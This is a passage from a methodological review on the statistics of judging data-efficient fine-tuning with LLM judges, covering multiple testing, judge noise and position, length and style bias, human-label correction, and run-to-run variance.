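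False positives accumulate in the same way. At the 5% level, half of them favour the selected data, so each test of a method with no real effect has a 2.5% chance of producing a significant win. With six independent tests, the chance of at least one such win is $1 - 0.975^6$, or 14%. With 20 tests it is 40%. Correlation between the tests lowers these chances, but it also makes false wins tend to occur together, for example when every subset is compared with the same full-data model and that model happened to score low.

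The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With six subset sizes on 80 items, that raises the detectable win rate from 62.5% to 65.6%. Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when results are correlated, so Arawjo compared eleven approaches on simulated experiments with 3 to 20 models. Romano–Wolf, a resampling method that accounts for the correlations, did best with 30 or more items, but it was unreliable when nearly all the answers were right or nearly all were wrong. For intervals, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni.

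Corrections for multiple comparisons control how often a worthless method appears to work. They don't reduce the winning estimate, so a paper that reports its best subset with a corrected p-value still overstates the gain. A better approach is to choose the subset size on one set of questions and report the result on another. This removes the bias from choosing a size that happened to do well on the first set, but if the researcher tests the same trained models again, any advantage from a lucky training run remains. Removing that advantage requires retraining the chosen configuration.

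Another option that takes less compute is to average scores over several checkpoints instead of picking the best one. Wang compared two training runs on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. With one answer per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. After averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the difference was 3.5 standard errors. Averaging reduces the noise from individual answers and from the exact stopping point, but it can't replace training with another seed, because the five checkpoints all come from the same run.

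## What happens when the same answers are judged again

The calculations so far take the judge's verdicts as given. Researchers can test those verdicts by keeping the answers fixed and changing only the judging. Judge noise is variation in the verdicts when the same comparison is repeated. Judge bias is a preference that persists however many times the comparison is repeated, such as favoring whichever answer comes first.

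### The first measurements

Zheng and colleagues measured position bias when they introduced MT-Bench in 2023. They had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. They then showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. GPT-4 chose whichever answer came first for 30% of the pairs and whichever came second for 5%.

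Suppose two models are equally good and a paper always shows the selected-data model's answer first. At GPT-4's rates, that model would have a win rate of about 62.5% (all of the 30% plus half of the 65%), which is also the smallest true win rate that an 80-question test can reliably detect. Judging in both orders removes the advantage, but the resulting ties carry less information.

The same paper is the usual justification for trusting LLM judges. Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models ranging from the untuned LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. GPT-4's verdict matched a human's 85% of the time, while two humans matched each other 81% of the time. These figures leave out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, which removes about a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and humans. Including them lowers the figures to 66% and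 63%.

Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% for the closest pairs (guessing would give 50%) to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones.

### Asking the same judge again

The most detailed study of repeated judging, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), is small. It used 29 tasks, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, chosen to be close in quality. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at the default temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words). On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same question.

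That average combines 14 tasks on which the judges changed 2.9% of their verdicts with 15 on which they changed 23.6%. At temperature 0, which should remove the randomness, the overall rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to technical variation in OpenAI's service. But the experiment also shuffled the order of the answers between repeats, so some of the apparent noise is probably position bias.

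A single verdict matched the majority of 50 repeated verdicts in 86.6% of cases. Agreement rose to about 90% with three repeats and 95% with 11. For the 15 unstable tasks, reaching 90% took 15 repeats, and 50 repeats were not enough to reach 95%.

The figure of 11 applies to getting each individual question right. A benchmark needs only the average, where changes in opposite directions mostly cancel. In LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the post that introduced Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo judged one model's 500 answers three times at temperature 0, and the scores were 23.05, 22.93 and 22.75. In *DR Tulu* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored each of three fixed sets of 300 to 900 outputs twice, and the averages moved by 1.3, 0.2 and 0.3 points. *MLIRBench* (2026), a benchmark on reasoning about compilers, repeatedly judged nine models' answers to 100 problems, and no model's score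 moved by more than 1.15 points out of 100.

Such shifts matter more when the models' scores are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, repeated each judgment ten times on 200 items per task. The uncertainty was small compared with the full range of scores but about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

Yagubyan's figures also put a rough limit on how much repeated judging can reduce the standard error. If a judge gives its minority verdict on a question with probability $f$, judge noise adds a variance of $f(1-f)$ for that question. This averages at most 0.107 over the stable and unstable tasks together. In a contest between equal models with no ties, the total variance per question, including judge noise, is 0.25. On 80 questions, unlimited repeats could therefore cut the standard error from 5.6 points to 4.2 at best. The remaining error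 comes mainly from the choice of questions.

Other judges have been less stable on MT-Bench itself. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) had three open-weight models compare 761 pairs of MT-Bench answers three times each. The most consistent, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Newer models do better. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) had five current models judge 500 comparisons from Chatbot Arena three times each. They gave the same verdict all three times in 81% to 100% of cases.

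### Swapping the order and rewording the prompt

Judges have also become less sensitive to the order of the answers. Han and Kim's five models gave the same verdict in both orders for 78.5% to 89.4% of the comparisons. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 adversarial answer pairs. The smallest judge changed 32% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, and four releases of the MiniMax model changed 12% to 15%.

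These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 65% in 2023, because Zheng and colleagues deliberately used nearly identical answers. Two fine-tunes of one base model probably give more similar answers than two unrelated systems in Chatbot Arena. Position bias in a data-selection experiment may therefore be worse than the 2026 figures suggest.

The wording of the judge's prompt can matter as much as the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose from 24% to 56%, because part of its bias was towards the name "Assistant A". GPT-4's consistency barely changed.

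Yagubyan tested two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions and two judges, running each question 20 times per prompt and judge. The majority verdict changed in five of the 20 question-judge pairs, the 25% that the paper reports. The 95% interval is about 11% to 47%, and even that is too narrow because both judges saw the same ten questions. Some verdicts would probably have changed if the original prompt had been rerun, since a majority of 20 is unstable on a close question. Yang and colleagues found on LLMBar that stronger judges were more stable across prompts.

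### Switching to another judge

A different judge usually gives different scores. The clearest early example on MT-Bench is in *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024), where the same answers from one model scored 3.36 with GPT-4 as the judge and 2.48 with GPT-4 Turbo. That 0.88-point drop is larger than DEITA's 0.62-point lead over random data.

If a judge is equally strict with every model, its strictness doesn't bias a comparison in which it scores both models. It can bias the comparison when a paper has only its own model judged and copies the other model's score from an older publication.

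Judges often differ, though, in which models they score highly. LMSYS scored Arena-Hard answers with both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Yi-34B-Chat rose from 23.1 under GPT-4 Turbo to 46.6 under Claude, while GPT-4-0613 fell from 37.9 to 30.6, which put Yi-34B-Chat ahead. All three Claude 3 models scored 11 to 17 points higher with Claude as the judge.

In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered MT-Bench ten times and then scored all the answers, including their own. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. Four judges put Gemini 3 Flash ahead of GPT-5.2 by 0.11 to 0.19 points, while GPT-5.2 put itself ahead by 0.47. The lead of Llama 3.3 70B over the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B ranged from 1.42 points with Gemini as judge to −0.15 with Qwen as judge.

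Zhu and colleagues attribute more than 94% of the variance in an MT-Bench score to the choice of judge. That figure is for one model's absolute score, so it includes the judge's general strictness, which cancels out in a comparison between models. In their more relevant ranking test, they repeatedly drew one judge at random to score five answers per question. In 51% of the draws, the top model differed from the one that all five judges together ranked first. Rotating the five judges across the answers, with the same number of scores, reduced this to 20%.

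Judges agree much more on other benchmarks. *Magis-Bench* (2026), which tests legal work at the level of a magistrate, reports that four judges ranked the models almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. On a mental-health benchmark, four of Zhu and colleagues' five judges also ranked the models in the same order. In *MLIRBench*, a second judge raised some scores by 1.2 points and others by as much as 6.7, but the order of the models was more stable. Judges probably agree more when the task has clear criteria or the models differ a lot, and the criteria for MT-Bench's open questions are less clear.

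Yagubyan's two judges agreed on 22 of 29 tasks, or 76%. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51. With only 29 tasks, the 95% interval for the agreement rate is roughly 58% to 88%. Both judges also came from OpenAI. In three of the seven disagreements, one judge declared a tie and the other picked a winner.

### When the judge gets an update

Papers often name their judge only as "GPT-4", though the model behind a name can change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter by comparing neighbouring versions of three open-weight judges on the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a set of specially constructed examples, but on the ordinary proposals the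 difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

The update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 caused a bigger problem. The new version gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, so it could hardly rank them, yet it still wrote a sensible and specific justification for each one. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores. On code reviews, the same version could still tell good work from bad, so a judge that passes a check on one task can fail on another.

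*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five model version changes on student essays. Agreement with human graders clearly rose in two and clearly fell in two. Claude Sonnet's agreement rose from version 4 to 4.5, then fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6. Yang and colleagues, however, found no significant difference in accuracy between any consecutive MiniMax releases on three sets of answer pairs.

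A data-efficiency claim needs scores from the same dated version of the judge for both the selected-data and full-data models. A result from 2023 may be impossible to reproduce exactly if the provider has withdrawn the judge version used.

### Why repeats cannot remove bias

Suppose people would find two models equally good, but on every question the judge has a 60% chance of picking the model trained on selected data. Averaging the verdicts over many repeats gives a very precise win rate of 60%, which is still 10 points too high.

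Majority voting makes the problem worse because it turns a slight lean on each question into a near-certain win. Taking the majority of 11 repeats on each question raises the win rate to about 75%, and taking the majority of 51 raises it to 93%. Repeats are useful for estimating a win rate only if the researcher averages them.

Han and Kim's results show the same limit with real judges. Human votes gave a clear winner in 23 pairs of systems. For each judge, Han and Kim drew samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts per pair and checked whether at least 95% of the samples favoured the system that humans preferred. The last column of the table counts the pairs where none of the three sample sizes met that threshold.

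| Judge | Same verdict in three repeats | Same verdict in both orders | Rank correlation with humans | Pairs where more verdicts did not help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 85.8% | 0.89 | 1 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.2% | 83.0% | 0.89 | 1 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.8% | 89.4% | 0.67 | 8 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.5% | 87.6% | 0.67 | 6 of 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80.7% | 78.5% | 0.17 | 16 of 23 |

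GPT-6 Luna usually repeated its verdicts, yet its ranking of the nine systems had little to do with the human one. Opus 5.5 was the least sensitive to order but disagreed with the voters more than the cheaper Haiku 4.5 did. (That doesn't make Opus wrong, since Arena voters are not experts and may reward the weaker answer.)

Using several judges helps only if their errors differ. Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the human result on 22 of the 23 pairs, and both were wrong about the same one, so checking one against the other did not reveal the error. A majority vote of all five judges did no better than the best single judge. Yang and colleagues found that when Qwen3-1.7B got an LLMBar question wrong, it tended to get it wrong every time. Using five votes instead of one raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

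### Correcting the judge with human labels

Researchers commonly check a judge on a small human-labelled sample, report high agreement, and then run a significance test on the judge's scores. Arawjo shows with the evalstats simulations that this can produce far more false positives than the intended 5%. For grades from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement between judge and humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call "almost perfect". The rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For right-or-wrong scores, higher agreement did reduce false positives, but the rate could still be about 37% at a κ of 0.81.

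Agreement measures how closely the judge matches people item by item, whereas a comparison depends on whether the judge's remaining errors favour one side. When a judge has little random error, even a small bias becomes statistically significant. The simulations included such a bias, and in control runs without it the false positive rate stayed at 5%. They show the effect a biased judge can have, but don't estimate how many judges are biased.

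The remedy Arawjo recommends is prediction-powered inference, which uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate the judge's error and subtracts it. Suppose an LLM judge gives the selected-data model a win rate of 58% on 805 items. The researcher picks 100 of these items at random and has people compare the same answers without knowing which model wrote which. On those 100 items, the judge's win rate is 60% and the human one is 54%, so the judge seems to favour the selected-data model by 6 points. The corrected win rate is 58 − 6 = 52%. In general,

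$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} j_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in L}(j_i - h_i)$$

where $j_i$ is the judge's score on item $i$, $h_i$ is the human score, and $L$ is the random sample of $n$ labelled items out of $N$.

The 6 points are themselves an estimate from 100 items, so the confidence interval has to include that uncertainty. Subtracting the error and then treating all 805 corrected scores as human verdicts would make the interval far too narrow. The version in evalstats also gives the judge's scores less weight when they predict the human ones poorly. The result is then about as precise as one from

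$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

human labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between judge and human scores.

Arawjo's worked example uses 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. Six LLM judges scored the essays, and their average agreed well with human raters (κ = 0.66). A test on the judges' scores found a difference between the topics (p = 0.0002). After a correction based on 30 human-labelled essays per topic, p was 0.31. Trained raters had also scored all the essays, and a test on their scores gave p = 0.47. The judges had overrated the essays on one topic and slightly underrated those on another.

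Arawjo picked these topics because the human scores were nearly equal, so the case shows that such an error can happen but doesn't show that it is common. The corrected test was also only as precise as about 47 human ratings per topic, so it could have missed a small real difference. But the choice of essays for the raters to label does not explain the false positive. Over 300 random choices of the labelled essays, the corrected test found a significant difference 5% of the time, as it should.

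The labelled items must be a random sample, and the researcher must not have used them to tune the judge's prompt. Evalstats gives no result with fewer than 15 labels per condition, and Arawjo advises at least 30. The package does not yet handle win rates directly, but the basic correction for an average applies to them.

Those minimums keep the statistics valid, but they are far too small for most data-efficiency claims. With 805 judged items, 30 human labels and a $\rho^2$ of 0.4, which Arawjo considers good enough to make a judge worthwhile, the corrected result is about as precise as one from 49 human labels. At the 36% tie rate assumed earlier, that is enough to reliably detect only win rates of 66% or more. To detect a win rate of 54%, people would have to label about 770 of the 805 items, so the judge would save them almost no work.

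### What agreement with human rankings proves

Benchmark developers usually defend an LLM judge by showing that it ranks models similarly to humans on Chatbot Arena. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* that this is not enough. They also measured separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, using 20 models ranging from Vicuna-33B to GPT-4 Turbo.

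| Benchmark | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Separability | Pairs separated, of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 89.9% | 22.6% | 43 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 91.9% | 83.2% | 158 |
| Arena-Hard | 93.2% | 87.4% | 166 |

MT-Bench's ranking of models correlates with the human ranking almost as well as Arena-Hard's does, but MT-Bench separates only about a quarter as many pairs of models. A pair counts as separated only if the two confidence intervals don't overlap. This is stricter than requiring a significant difference, so a paired test would separate more pairs on all three benchmarks. The comparison between benchmarks is still informative, and it weakens the evidence in papers that rely on MT-Bench.

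Even Arena-Hard's 87.4% is weak evidence about data selection. The 20 models on the LMSYS leaderboard scored from 8.6 to 82.6, most with intervals of about 2 points on each side. With scores that spread out, a benchmark can get the overall order nearly right and still be unreliable on close pairs. If two models' true scores are 1 point apart and their errors are independent, intervals of that width imply Arena-Hard would put them in the wrong order about one time in four. Li and colleagues give checkpoints from the same training run as an example of this difficult case, and two fine-tunes of one base model are a similar case.

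More questions would reduce this kind of error, but a judge can also be wrong about a particular kind of difference while ranking most models correctly. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports that in a web search example, LLM judges rated every system that used a language model to rank results higher than certain reference systems that should have beaten them all.

The most relevant test is therefore to compare human and LLM verdicts on the selected-data and full-data models themselves. The AlpaGasus study included a small human comparison of this kind, in which the subset model's win rate was 59.4%, with an interval of roughly 54% to 65% that accounts only for the choice of prompts. This result supports GPT-4's verdict on which model was better for that one pair, and it is better evidence than any correlation with a leaderboard.

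## Answer length and style as a rival explanation

A selected subset can beat the full dataset without being better data. If a selection method favours long, polished responses, a model trained on them learns to write that way, and LLM judges tend to prefer such answers. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 on all of Alpaca, and its answers on AlpacaEval averaged 586 characters. When they trained it on Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses instead, the average was 1,810.

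As with any judge bias, a confidence interval can't reveal this problem, because more questions only narrow the interval around the inflated win rate. Retraining both models wouldn't help either, because the model retrained on the selected data would also write long answers.

### Training on the 1,000 longest answers

Zhao and colleagues tested whether elaborate selection methods beat sorting by length. They compared the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses with all of Alpaca, LIMA's 1,000 examples, and the 1,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT graded highest (a smaller version of AlpaGasus). GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 judged the answers to 1,030 questions, from the same five sets that Jiang and colleagues used.

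With LLaMA2-7B, both judges preferred the model trained on the longest responses over all three alternatives. Against LIMA, GPT-4 gave it 46.3% wins and 28.3% losses, a win rate of 59% when ties count as half a win. ChatGPT had graded most of these long responses only 3.5, so AlpaGasus would have excluded them.

The results on AlpacaEval are less clear. The table gives plain win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, with the average number of characters per answer in brackets.

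| Training data | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 2.74% (586) | 3.42% (450) | 3.90% (556) |
| 1,000 highest-graded | 2.69% (745) | 4.91% (502) | 4.87% (540) |
| LIMA | 2.74% (1,360) | 6.76% (1,197) | 5.64% (1,097) |
| 1,000 longest | 3.16% (1,810) | 7.13% (937) | 4.80% (1,104) |
| 1,000 longest, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 6.00% (1,732) | 11.74% (1,170) | 8.44% (1,646) |

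Length alone doesn't explain these numbers. With LLaMA2-7B, the LIMA model wrote more than twice as much as the full-data model and had the same win rate. With LLaMA2-13B, the highest-graded examples did as well as the longest ones with answers half as long. (Many of these gaps are under a point, so some of the pattern may be chance.)

The last row suggests that presentation matters more. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to criticise each of the 1,000 long responses and write a better one with the same content, for example by adding bullet points or adjusting the level of detail. Training LLaMA2-7B on the rewritten responses nearly doubled its win rate, while its answers became slightly shorter. GPT-3.5 may also have corrected some mistakes, so the gain may not come entirely from style, but correcting for length would not remove it.

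### The authors' checks on length

Zhao and colleagues ran several checks and considered them conclusive evidence that length bias did not explain their results. The checks vary a lot in strength:

- They doubled the maximum answer length for their best LLaMA2-7B model. The average answer grew from 1,801 to 2,478 characters and the win rate barely moved. But a higher limit only changes answers that had hit the old one, and many of those were probably rambling already.
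- They stopped the full-data model from ending an answer before 150 tokens (words or word fragments). Judges still preferred the model trained on long responses. This is weak evidence too, since a model forced to continue after it has finished will often write padding.
- They asked the Mistral full-data model for a set number of paragraphs, which brought its answers to 197 tokens on average, against 184 for the model trained on long responses. The latter still won with both judges. This is a much better test, but no such prompt worked on LLaMA2-7B.
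- They collected 425 human votes on 100 questions, telling the voters to ignore length and an engaging tone. The model trained on the longest responses had a win rate of 71% against the full-data model.

Together, the last two checks make it unlikely that length is the whole explanation. They don't show that the selected data was better, because the training also differed. The models trained on 1,000 examples made 15 passes through their data and could learn from examples of up to 2,048 tokens, while the full-data model made three passes with a limit of 512.

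The size of the advantage also depends on the type of test. With PaLM 2 as judge, the model trained on the longest Alpaca responses had a win rate of 81% against one trained on 1,000 random responses. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades one answer at a time, the same two models scored 3.96 and 3.74, a gap too small to be significant under the assumptions used earlier. One possible reason is that a difference in length affects the judgment more when the two answers are compared side by side.

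### What length control does

The length-controlled win rate, which appeared two months after *Long Is More for Alignment*, is now the usual correction. Dubois and colleagues calculate it from the regression described earlier. They estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, using all the models on the leaderboard, and fit the other coefficients separately for each model. They then set the length term to zero.

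If a model is exactly as good as GPT-4 Turbo but typically writes answers one standard deviation longer, and its length coefficient is 0.6, the regression predicts a win rate of $\text{logistic}(0.6 \times \tanh 1)$, or 61%. Without the length term, it predicts $\text{logistic}(0)$, or 50%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by changing only the prompt. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own standard answers from 50% to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%. With length control, these rates were 51.6% and 41.9%. Length control also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models the increase was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

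The method is particularly weak for testing data-efficiency claims. GPT-4 Turbo's answers average 2,049 characters, several times the length of a typical answer from a model trained on Alpaca. The regression therefore has few Alpaca answers of equal length to fit and must extrapolate, so the result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the length effect. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated this problem by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, which gave a plain win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled one of 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large length coefficients lowered the latter to 12.2%. Using the same regression to compare the selected-data and full-data models directly would usually require less extrapolation.

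### Style that length control leaves in

The AlpacaEval correction does not adjust for lists, headings, tone or a judge's bias toward its own writing style. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang extended the approach to human votes by adding the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists to the regression. With this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added controls for emoji and how positive the answer sounds.

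For LLM judges, formatting may matter more than length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four judges preferred the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while the fifth, GPT-4o, was close to neutral. Two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time on average. With so few pairs, the human figure could easily be off by 15 points, but the judges at the top of the range clearly favored formatting more than the humans did.

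Some newer work tries to correct the judge itself. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) tests judges on research ideas that have the same substance but are written in different styles. It also adds a module that identifies the style features and gives the judge instructions for discounting them. The next study suggests that instructions alone may not be enough.

### Judge preferences and measured ability

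*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the models that judges prefer also do better on questions with known answers. It combines 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 test items on world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The table shows the results for LLaMA-3-8B after instruction tuning on two large datasets, and after adding preference tuning to one of them.

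| Training data | Examples | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard (LLM judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 mix | 330,000 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Magpie | 450,000 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then DPO | 510,000 | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

The Magpie model scored lower than the Tulu model on all three measured abilities, but its Arena-Hard score was four times as high. Preference tuning then more than doubled that score, while the knowledge score fell by 1.8 points. The safety score rose by 5 points, so the judge was not rewarding style alone.

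The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that judge preferences do not correlate with these abilities, but the paper's leaderboard comparison doesn't support it. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard correlated at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two benchmarks with fixed answers. With so few models, the 95% interval around 0.51 runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.9, so the true relationship could be strong or absent.

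Feuer and colleagues also had judges rate each answer on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. Across models, the average style rating correlated at 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. A judge that likes an answer may rate it highly on everything, so these correlations don't prove that only style counts. In the paper's factor analysis of 12,000 verdicts, ratings for style, completeness and correctness mostly moved together, which supports this explanation.

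An experiment that altered one model's answers is more convincing because the researchers knew what had changed. The table gives the relative drop in the Arena-Hard score, with GPT-4o-mini as judge.

| Change to every answer | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge's prompt included an explicit instruction not to favour longer responses, but shortening the answers still lowered the score almost five times as much as adding an error. Part of that drop was probably deserved, because GPT-4o-mini was told to shorten the answers by removing helpful tips and all comments from code, which some users would miss. Wu and Aji had earlier found a similar pattern with deliberately flawed answers in *Style Over Substance*. Evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably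 than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

The SOS-Bench results bear directly on whether less data is better. Among the instruction-tuning datasets that Feuer and colleagues compared, dataset size and prompt variety predicted performance on knowledge, instruction following and safety better than the curation method did. Arena-Hard was the only exception. Tests with Mistral-7B showed the same trends, but weaker.

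This is evidence against the general idea that 1,000 good examples are enough, but it does not directly test the data-efficiency claim, because the datasets came from different sources and Feuer and colleagues did not compare each one with its own best subset. Size was not sufficient either, since a coding dataset with 2.83 million examples produced a model that was worse at coding than one trained on a mathematics dataset with 400,000.

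### Why the gain may be partly real

Alpaca's responses are often too short to be much use. In the example Zhao and colleagues showed their human voters, the request was for a slide introducing Cantonese. One answer gave the number of speakers and where they live, while the other described a map and a light blue background. Preferring the longer answer in this case isn't a bias.

Length may also be a fair proxy for information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides the quality a judge perceives into desirability, which does not depend on length, and information mass, which does. Two experiments suggest that adding text without useful content does little to raise scores. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025) doubled the length of 100 companies' climate disclosures by repeating the text, and the LLM's scores hardly changed. Feuer and colleagues added references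 to a model's answers, and the model's Arena-Hard score fell by almost half.

Regressions on existing answers cannot show how much of the length effect is bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after accounting for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. The longer answers may have contained more relevant medical information. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. In such cases, correcting for length would also remove some of the real difference in quality.

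Results on tests scored without an LLM judge are mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that training on the longest responses raised the average on a set of multiple-choice tests by about one point over the base model, while training on full Alpaca barely changed it. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, also report that selecting long examples helped on tasks with exact answers, particularly for LLaMA-3-8B. On IFEval, however, Yang and colleagues at Meta found that a model trained on the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses scored 19.4%, against 36.2% for one trained on the full dataset. Models trained on 1,000 examples chosen in other ways scored between 18% and 27%, so most of that loss probably came from the small size of the subset rather than the length of its responses.

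In a sense, the original theory also predicts a win on style. If fine-tuning mainly teaches style, as Zhou and colleagues argued in LIMA, better data should produce better style. The disagreement is then about whether users rate that style as highly as the judge does, and whether achieving it requires a new training set.

### Evidence that would separate the two

An easy first test is to ask the full-data model for fuller answers and compare the two models again at several matched lengths. If the full-data model's disadvantage disappears, the selected data taught a habit that one line in the prompt could have produced. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) deliberately varies answer length to estimate its length adjustment, which is safer than relying on the lengths the models happen to produce. Small models may ignore the request for fuller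 answers, as LLaMA2-7B did.

Researchers can also train a control model, with identical settings, on random examples that have the same distribution of response lengths as the selected ones. A selection method that finds better data should beat this control. If it only beats an ordinary random subset, length is the simpler explanation. To control for formatting, a third model could rewrite both models' answers in one plain style before judging, provided someone checks that it hasn't corrected errors or dropped content.

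It is harder to test whether fuller answers are better for users, because people who vote quickly also favor length and formatting. A test would need people to use the answers for a real task, and would record whether they succeeded, how long they took and how many errors they missed. If people did better with the selected-data model's answers, that would be a real gain, even if it came entirely from longer answers. If they did no better and spent more time reading, the judge's preference would be a bias.

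## What happens when the same training run is repeated

The table of detectable differences above is based on an assumed standard deviation of 1 point in a model's score across retraining runs. To measure the actual figure, researchers train the same base model on the same data several times with different random seeds (a seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator) and see how much the scores vary. Many have done this on tests with right and wrong answers, but few on chat benchmarks with an LLM judge.

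### What a new seed changes

The seed sets the order in which the model sees the training examples. In full fine-tuning, every run starts from the same pre-trained weights, so this order is usually the main difference between runs. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, leaves those weights unchanged and trains small added matrices called adapters. Some of these matrices start at random values, which the seed also sets.

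Two runs with the same seed can differ too. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and rounding then makes the sums differ slightly. These differences can build up over many training steps. In *LODESTAR* (2026), which trains a prompting component by reinforcement learning, repeating a run with the same seed moved the average score by 0.10 points, while three runs with different data seeds had a standard deviation of 0.54. The same-seed difference also includes random choices that the model makes during reinforcement learning, so hardware probably matters even less in ordinary fine-tuning.

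Answer sampling adds noise after training, and researchers can measure it by having one trained model answer the same questions again. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that during the development of the Olmo 3 models, AlpacaEval scores had a standard deviation of 1.24 points over three repeats for each of 14 models. That figure includes any judge noise. If a team retrained such a model and scored each version once, the scores would vary by about that much even if every training run produced an identical model.

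The scores of models trained on random data also depend on which examples are drawn. To include this variation, a study has to draw a new subset for every run. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) trained with three seeds but kept each random subset fixed, so its standard deviations (at most 0.66 points for random data) exclude it. Differences between random subsets may explain part of the gap between DEITA's two MT-Bench scores for random data.

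Sometimes a new seed changes less than researchers think. Li (2026) found in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* that the seed never reached the component that shuffles the data, so runs with "different" seeds were identical. A reported standard deviation of exactly zero is therefore a reason to check the code. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed changed the starting weights but not the order of the data, so the paper describes its standard deviations as a lower bound.

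### How much the scores move

On exactly scored tests, results often vary by well under a point between repeated runs. In *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models three times per method and tested them on general knowledge, arithmetic and programming. The standard deviations were 0.13 to 0.8 points. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found 0.4 to 0.8 points over five seeds on a tool-use task. In *Advantageous Parameter Expansion Training Makes Better Large Language Models* (2025), three instruction-tuning runs of LLaMA2-7B scored 42.8, 43.2 and 43.1.

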